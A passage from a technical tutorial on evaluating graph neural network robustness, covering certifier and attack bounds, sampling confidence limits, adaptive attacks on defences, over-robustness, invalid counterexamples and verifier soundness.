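| certificate | 120 | 102 |
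| counterexample | 50 | 30 |
| undecided | 30 | 24 |
| total | 200 | 156 |

The robust share of this test set lies between 60% and 75%. With the certifier alone, the evaluator would know only that the share lies between 60% and 100%, and might wrongly describe all 80 uncertified graphs as fragile. With the attack alone, the range would be 0% to 75%. If the evaluator then reported that "75% of the graphs are robust", they would be counting the 30 undecided graphs as robust without proof.

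An exact verifier may settle the 30 undecided graphs. With a limit of 300 seconds per graph, this takes at most 9,000 seconds (2.5 core-hours), or about 20 minutes on eight cores. Some graphs may still time out, but each one the verifier settles narrows the gap between the bounds by half a percentage point. If it certifies 18 and finds counterexamples for the other 12, exactly 69% of the test graphs are robust.

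### From the test set to the population

The range of 60% to 75% has no sampling error because it describes only these 200 graphs. To draw a conclusion about all the molecules the network will be used on, the evaluator needs a random sample of them and a margin for sampling error.

The certifier would succeed on some unknown share $p$ of the population, and the population's robust share is at least $p$. The number of certificates in a random sample follows a binomial distribution, so a lower limit for $p$ is the value that solves

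$$\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(200, p) \ge 120) = 0.025,$$

which is about 52.8%. In the same way, the evaluator gets an upper limit from the 150 graphs without a known counterexample by solving $\Pr(\mathrm{Bin}(200, p) \le 150) = 0.025$, which gives about 80.8%. Each limit fails in at most 2.5% of samples, so with at least 95% confidence the population's robust share lies between roughly 53% and 81%.

If the exact verifier settles all 30 graphs and the share is 69%, the same calculation gives 62% to 75%. The width falls from 28 percentage points to 13. The remaining width is sampling error, which no verifier can remove, and halving it would take about four times as many graphs.

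Many published percentages can't be generalized to the whole graph because the inputs aren't a random sample. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, for example, uses 50 correctly classified target nodes per experiment. Ten have the highest degrees, ten the lowest degrees, ten the largest margins and ten the smallest margins, and the other ten are chosen at random. This mixture does make it harder for an attack to score well by avoiding well-connected nodes.

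### Robust and correct

In the example, 102 graphs have both a certificate and a correct label, and another 24 correctly labeled graphs are undecided. The share of graphs that are both robust and correct is therefore between 51% and 63%. The network also gives 18 certified graphs the wrong label, and no change within the budget will correct those labels.

The evaluator can calculate this range only by counting robustness and correctness jointly. Suppose a paper reports only an accuracy of 78% and a robust share of 60% to 75%. All 44 misclassified graphs might be among the 120 certified ones, which would leave only 76 graphs, or 38%, known to be both robust and correct. The share that is both could also be as high as 75%. The table narrows this range from 37 percentage points to 12 without further computation.

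### Comparing two models

Suppose the network above, model A, has bounds of 60% and 75%, and model B has bounds of 50% and 65% on the same graphs at the same budget. Both of A's bounds are higher, but A's robust share might be 60% and B's 65%. The bounds show that A is more robust only if A's lower bound exceeds B's upper bound. This holds even though both models are tested on the same graphs, because each undecided graph could be robust or not for each model. Once the exact verifier has established 69% for A, which exceeds B's upper bound of 65%, A is shown to be more robust on this test set. A claim about the population would again need an allowance for sampling.

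The robustly trained Citeseer network of 2019 passed this test against the ordinary one. Comparisons of lower bounds alone are more common but less conclusive. Chen and colleagues trained networks on Citeseer using both labelled and unlabelled nodes. The certified share at twelve flips was 77.78% with a penalty based on the 2019 dual and 77.88% with one based on their polyhedra method. Without upper bounds, an evaluator cannot tell which network is more robust. This is true even when the difference is large. An ordinarily trained network in that experiment had a certified share of 25.51%, but training with the penalties might in principle have made the other networks easier to certify without making them more robust.

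A ranking can also depend on what the attacker is allowed to do. Chen and colleagues generally certified more nodes on Cora than on Citeseer when the attacker could alter the graph separately for each target, but the order reversed when the attacker had to use one altered graph for all targets. At more than 150 flips, they could not certify any Citeseer node separately, yet their collective certificate still guaranteed that some predictions would not change at 1,000 flips. A flip affects only nodes within two hops, so an attacker who has to spread flips over a large graph can't reach every node. An evaluator therefore has to decide which attacker matters before comparing models.

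### Combining certifiers

One valid proof or working counterexample is enough to establish whether a prediction is robust. An evaluator who runs several methods on the same network under the same budget can therefore take the union of their certificates and the union of their counterexamples. Chen and colleagues note that the 2019 dual and their own method certify slightly different sets of nodes, so running both gives a higher lower bound than running either alone.

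The results in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* show how much this can help. On ENZYMES, with two deletions and one rival class, the counts of which tool finished first imply these totals for the 600 graphs:

| | Certificates | Counterexamples | Range for the robust share |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCIP-MPNN | 398 | 93 | 66.3% to 84.5% |
| GNNev | 399 | 96 | 66.5% to 84.0% |
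| both together | 424 | 100 | 70.7% to 83.3% |

The gap falls from about 18 percentage points to under 13, and most of the gain is in the lower bound.

Verdicts also carry over between budgets. On CiteSeer, GNNev found 318 counterexamples at ten deletions but only 315 at 50, where it ran out of time on 17 nodes. The counterexamples at ten deletions remain valid at 50, so they settle at least three of those 17 nodes without further computation.

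The union rule fails if the certificates prove different things. A certificate for a smoothed classifier can't be combined with one for the original network, and a certificate against one rival class can't be combined with one against all rival classes.

### Finding the cause of a wide gap

The gap between a lower bound $L$ and an upper bound $U$ has two parts:

$$U - L = (R - L) + (U - R).$$

$R - L$ is the share of all inputs that are robust but that the certifier failed to prove robust, and $U - R$ is the share that are non-robust but that the attack failed to break. In the 200-graph example, the exact verifier found that 18 of the undecided graphs were robust and 12 were not, so the certifier accounted for 9 percentage points of the gap and the attack for 6.

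If there are too many undecided inputs to verify them all, the evaluator can verify a random sample. Suppose a citation graph has 3,000 undecided nodes and an exact verifier settles a random 50, of which 40 turn out to be robust. Then most of the gap comes from the certifier, and a tighter relaxation will narrow it more than a better attack. If the verifier times out on many of the 50, the evaluator should not assume that those nodes resemble the ones it settled.

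A different attack on the undecided inputs is another cheap test. New counterexamples show that the first attack was weak, but finding none doesn't show that it was strong. The choice of attack can matter a great deal even at the smallest budget. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* reports these success rates against an ordinary GCN on Cora with one changed edge and fixed weights:

| Attack | Targets misclassified |
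|---|---|
| L¹D-RND (simple rule based on degrees and features) | 13.2% |
| SGA | 26.3% |
| FGA | 27.9% |
| GOttack | 28.5% |
| PGD | 29.3% |
| Nettack | 29.6% |
| PR-BCD | 32.1% |

The simplest attack alone gives an upper bound of about 87% for these targets, while PR-BCD lowers it to 68%. The union of all seven attacks might lower it further. When only one change is allowed, an evaluator can also test every possible edge change at the target, which takes 2,707 runs of the network for each Cora paper. If none of them alters the prediction, it is robust to any single edge change at the target itself.

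The evaluator can use more computation to certify the same nodes, for example by optimising the slopes in the 2019 dual or splitting a few hidden units. If this produces new certificates, the earlier relaxation was too loose.

### Attacks that know the defence

An attack designed for an ordinary GCN can miss most of the counterexamples to the robustness of a network with a built-in defence. Mujkanovic, Geisler and colleagues (2023), in *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?*, surveyed 49 published defences and designed new adaptive attacks, which use full knowledge of the defence, against seven of them. Most earlier tests had found harmful changes using an undefended GCN and then applied them to the defended network.

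SVD-GCN, one of the seven, replaces the matrix of edges with a simplified version that keeps only its broadest patterns. This filters out most of the edges that Nettack tends to add. It also makes gradients unstable, so ordinary gradient attacks fail. During the search, Mujkanovic and colleagues replaced the filter with weights that estimate how much of each added edge would survive it, so that the attack favoured edges the filter lets through. They then tested the altered graph on the complete defence and confirmed that the attack worked. On Cora-ML, altering 2% of the edges pushed accuracy below 24%. The first working version of this attack took about three days to develop, whereas a defence that deletes edges between papers with dissimilar words took half an hour to break.

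The adaptive attacks lowered measured robustness by an average of 40% across the seven defences, and almost half of the defences did worse than an undefended GCN. The 40% is a drop in the area under a curve of accuracy against attack budget, so it can't be subtracted from an upper bound on the robust share. But it shows that an upper bound can be far too high if it comes from an attack that wasn't adapted to the defence.

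Mujkanovic and colleagues published their altered graphs as a minimum test for new defences. A defence that fails on one of them is not robust in the worst case, but one that passes may still be weak. They point out that SVD-GCN would partly pass if the collection didn't include the graphs made to attack it.

The problem persists in later work. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, which covers more than 453,000 experiments, tests GNNGuard, a defence that filters out edges between dissimilar nodes. On Cora, changing one edge made GNNGuard misclassify only 6% to 8% of the targets, compared with 13% to 32% for the ordinary GCN. However, the benchmark deliberately excludes attacks designed around each defence's core mechanism. Mujkanovic and colleagues had already found that deleting edges is unusually effective against GNNGuard, so the upper bound above 90% for these targets may be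 high mainly because the attacks were weak. The benchmark found only marginal differences between a version of PR-BCD that used the defended network and one that didn't. Access to the defended network may therefore matter less than designing the attack for its particular weakness.

### Changes that alter the right answer

Calling a changed prediction a failure assumes that the node's correct class has stayed the same. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, tested this assumption on synthetic graphs with two classes. They set the probability of an edge between two nodes of the same class and between two nodes of different classes, and they set how strongly each node's features indicated its class. They could therefore calculate a node's most likely class before and after an attack without using a trained network.

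The attack connected a target node to nodes of the other class. The table shows how often this changed the target's most likely class in two kinds of graph. The best possible classifier that uses only the features is 68.4% accurate in one kind, where the edges therefore carry much of the information, and 97.5% accurate in the other.

| Edges added to the target | Weak features | Strong features |
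|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 0.8% |
| 2 | 25.7% | 2.2% |
| 3 | 46.8% | 5.1% |
| 4 | 66.6% | 9.8% |
| two more than its degree | 99.4% | 24.8% |

With weak features and three added edges, a network that never changed its prediction would be wrong about nearly half of the altered targets it had originally classified correctly. Gosch and colleagues call this over-robustness. The certificates would still be valid, but a lower bound near 100% would be cause for concern. Some counterexamples would be cases where the network correctly changed its prediction in response to the added edges. The last row uses the budget from the 2018 Nettack experiment.

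It is harder to say how far this applies to real data. Gosch and colleagues found that a typical Cora-ML paper with one citation kept its predicted topic even after more than ten edges were added between it and papers on a single other topic. They suspect over-robustness in the most stable predictions but can't measure it, because nobody knows the true process that generated the graph. Whether the correct label stays the same after the graph changes also depends on the application. Forged citations don't change what a paper is about, even if they make another topic look more likely, so a classifier should ignore them. But changing a bond produces a different molecule, which may have different properties. The evaluator has to settle this before deciding whether a high robust share is desirable.

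Gosch and colleagues found that models rank in the same order under strong attacks whether or not the robustness measure accounts for changes in the true class, but the order can differ under weak attacks.

### Changes that can't happen

A budget may also include inputs that no attacker could produce. The case studies in *Exact Verification of Graph Neural Networks with Incremental Constraint Solving* show both a plausible attack and a doubtful one.

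One plausible attack on a network that detects fraudulent Amazon users is to change the length of the username, which is one of the network's 25 features and easy for a fraudster to choose. Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska let only this feature vary, between 1 and 10. GNNev found counterexamples for 29.1% of the sampled nodes, so at most 70.9% of the sample was robust to this change. The network, which takes the mean over neighbours, had this weakness despite being 97.55% accurate on its test set.

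The 29.1% applies only to the sampled Amazon users. The network had classified all of them correctly, and each had between 2 and 200 nodes within three hops. The sample was also roughly balanced between fraudulent and honest users, although honest users are far more common. If the attack worked on 50% of the fraudulent users and 8.2% of the honest ones, the average would be 29.1% in a balanced sample but only 12.4% in a population with 10% fraudulent users. For a fraud detector, the rate among fraudulent users is more useful than either average, because honest users have little reason to disguise themselves.

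GNNev represents each feature by a real number, so a counterexample could in principle have a username 6.4 characters long. The evaluator should round the length and run the network again to check whether the counterexample still works. GNNev's definition of the budget also allows the range to apply to every node within reach, in which case the attack may depend on renaming other users too.

The doubtful case is MUTAG, where the network predicts whether a molecule has a certain property. When the attacker could add or delete one edge, Liu, Lu and Kwiatkowska report false positives in 12.7% of cases for the network with mean aggregation. But such edits can easily produce a structure that can't exist as a molecule, and some of their examples are invalid. They don't report how many of the 12.7% were valid, so the figure shows that impossible structures can affect the network's predictions, but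 not how often a real molecule could cause a wrong one.

Impossible inputs don't invalidate certificates, but they can reduce the number of valid counterexamples. If a chemist finds that 20 of the 50 counterexamples in the 200-graph example are impossible molecules, those 20 graphs become undecided, since some other, valid change might still alter their labels. The lower bound stays at 60%, but the upper bound rises from 75% to 85%. A new search restricted to valid molecules might lower it again.

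### When the verifier is wrong

All these conclusions assume that the certificates are correct. If one tool certifies 65% of a set of inputs and an attack breaks 40% of them, the lower bound is 65% and the upper bound is 60%. At least 5% of the inputs have both a certificate and a counterexample, so either there is an error or the two methods used different networks or budgets. The evaluator can check the counterexamples directly, and if they are valid, the certificates are wrong. A loose bound doesn't produce this contradiction, which is why the fault in the 2019 dual code went unnoticed for years.

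Comparing verdicts input by input is safer than comparing totals, which can hide errors. On CiteSeer at ten deletions, GNNev certified 2,990 of 3,312 nodes, and SCIP-MPNN found counterexamples for 322. GNNev's lower bound and SCIP-MPNN's upper bound on the number of robust nodes are therefore both 2,990, so the totals look consistent. If both sets of verdicts were right, every node would have a verdict from at least one tool. But the counts of which tool finished first cover only 3,309 nodes. Unless those counts contain a mistake, at least three nodes have both a certificate from GNNev and a counterexample from SCIP-MPNN.

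Evaluators can also use known counterexamples to test a verifier. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) describes SoundnessBench, a set of problems for ordinary neural networks in which every instance has a counterexample. Some of these counterexamples are deliberately hard for standard attacks to find, and any verdict of "robust" probably indicates a bug in the verifier. An evaluator of a graph network can similarly run the certifier on the 50 graphs with counterexamples. This tests only cases that the attack could break, so certifying none of them as robust is weaker evidence of soundness than a good score on planted, hard-to-find counterexamples.

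A verifier's result can also hold for the mathematical network but fail for the program that runs it. Computers round numbers, so the order of additions can affect a sum. In double precision with rounding down, $2^{53} + 1 - 2^{53}$ gives 0 when computed from left to right, while $2^{53} - 2^{53} + 1$ gives 1. A graph network sums values from many neighbours, and parallel hardware may add them in a different order from one run to the next.

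Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, exploited such differences by designing networks that detect how the computer performs the arithmetic and change their behaviour accordingly. Every verifier they tested was vulnerable. This doesn't mean that certificates for ordinary GCNs are often wrong, because the networks they used were not graph networks and had weights designed to deceive. For an honestly trained network, rounding matters mostly when the margin is close to zero, so the evaluator can allow for it by requiring a certified margin above some small threshold. The threshold would not protect against a supplier who had hidden such behaviour in the weights.

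Checking the actual program would close this loophole, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that software verifiers scale poorly to large networks. The upper bound is easier to secure because, as Szász and colleagues point out, a search for counterexamples is valid for the deployed network if the search runs the deployed code.
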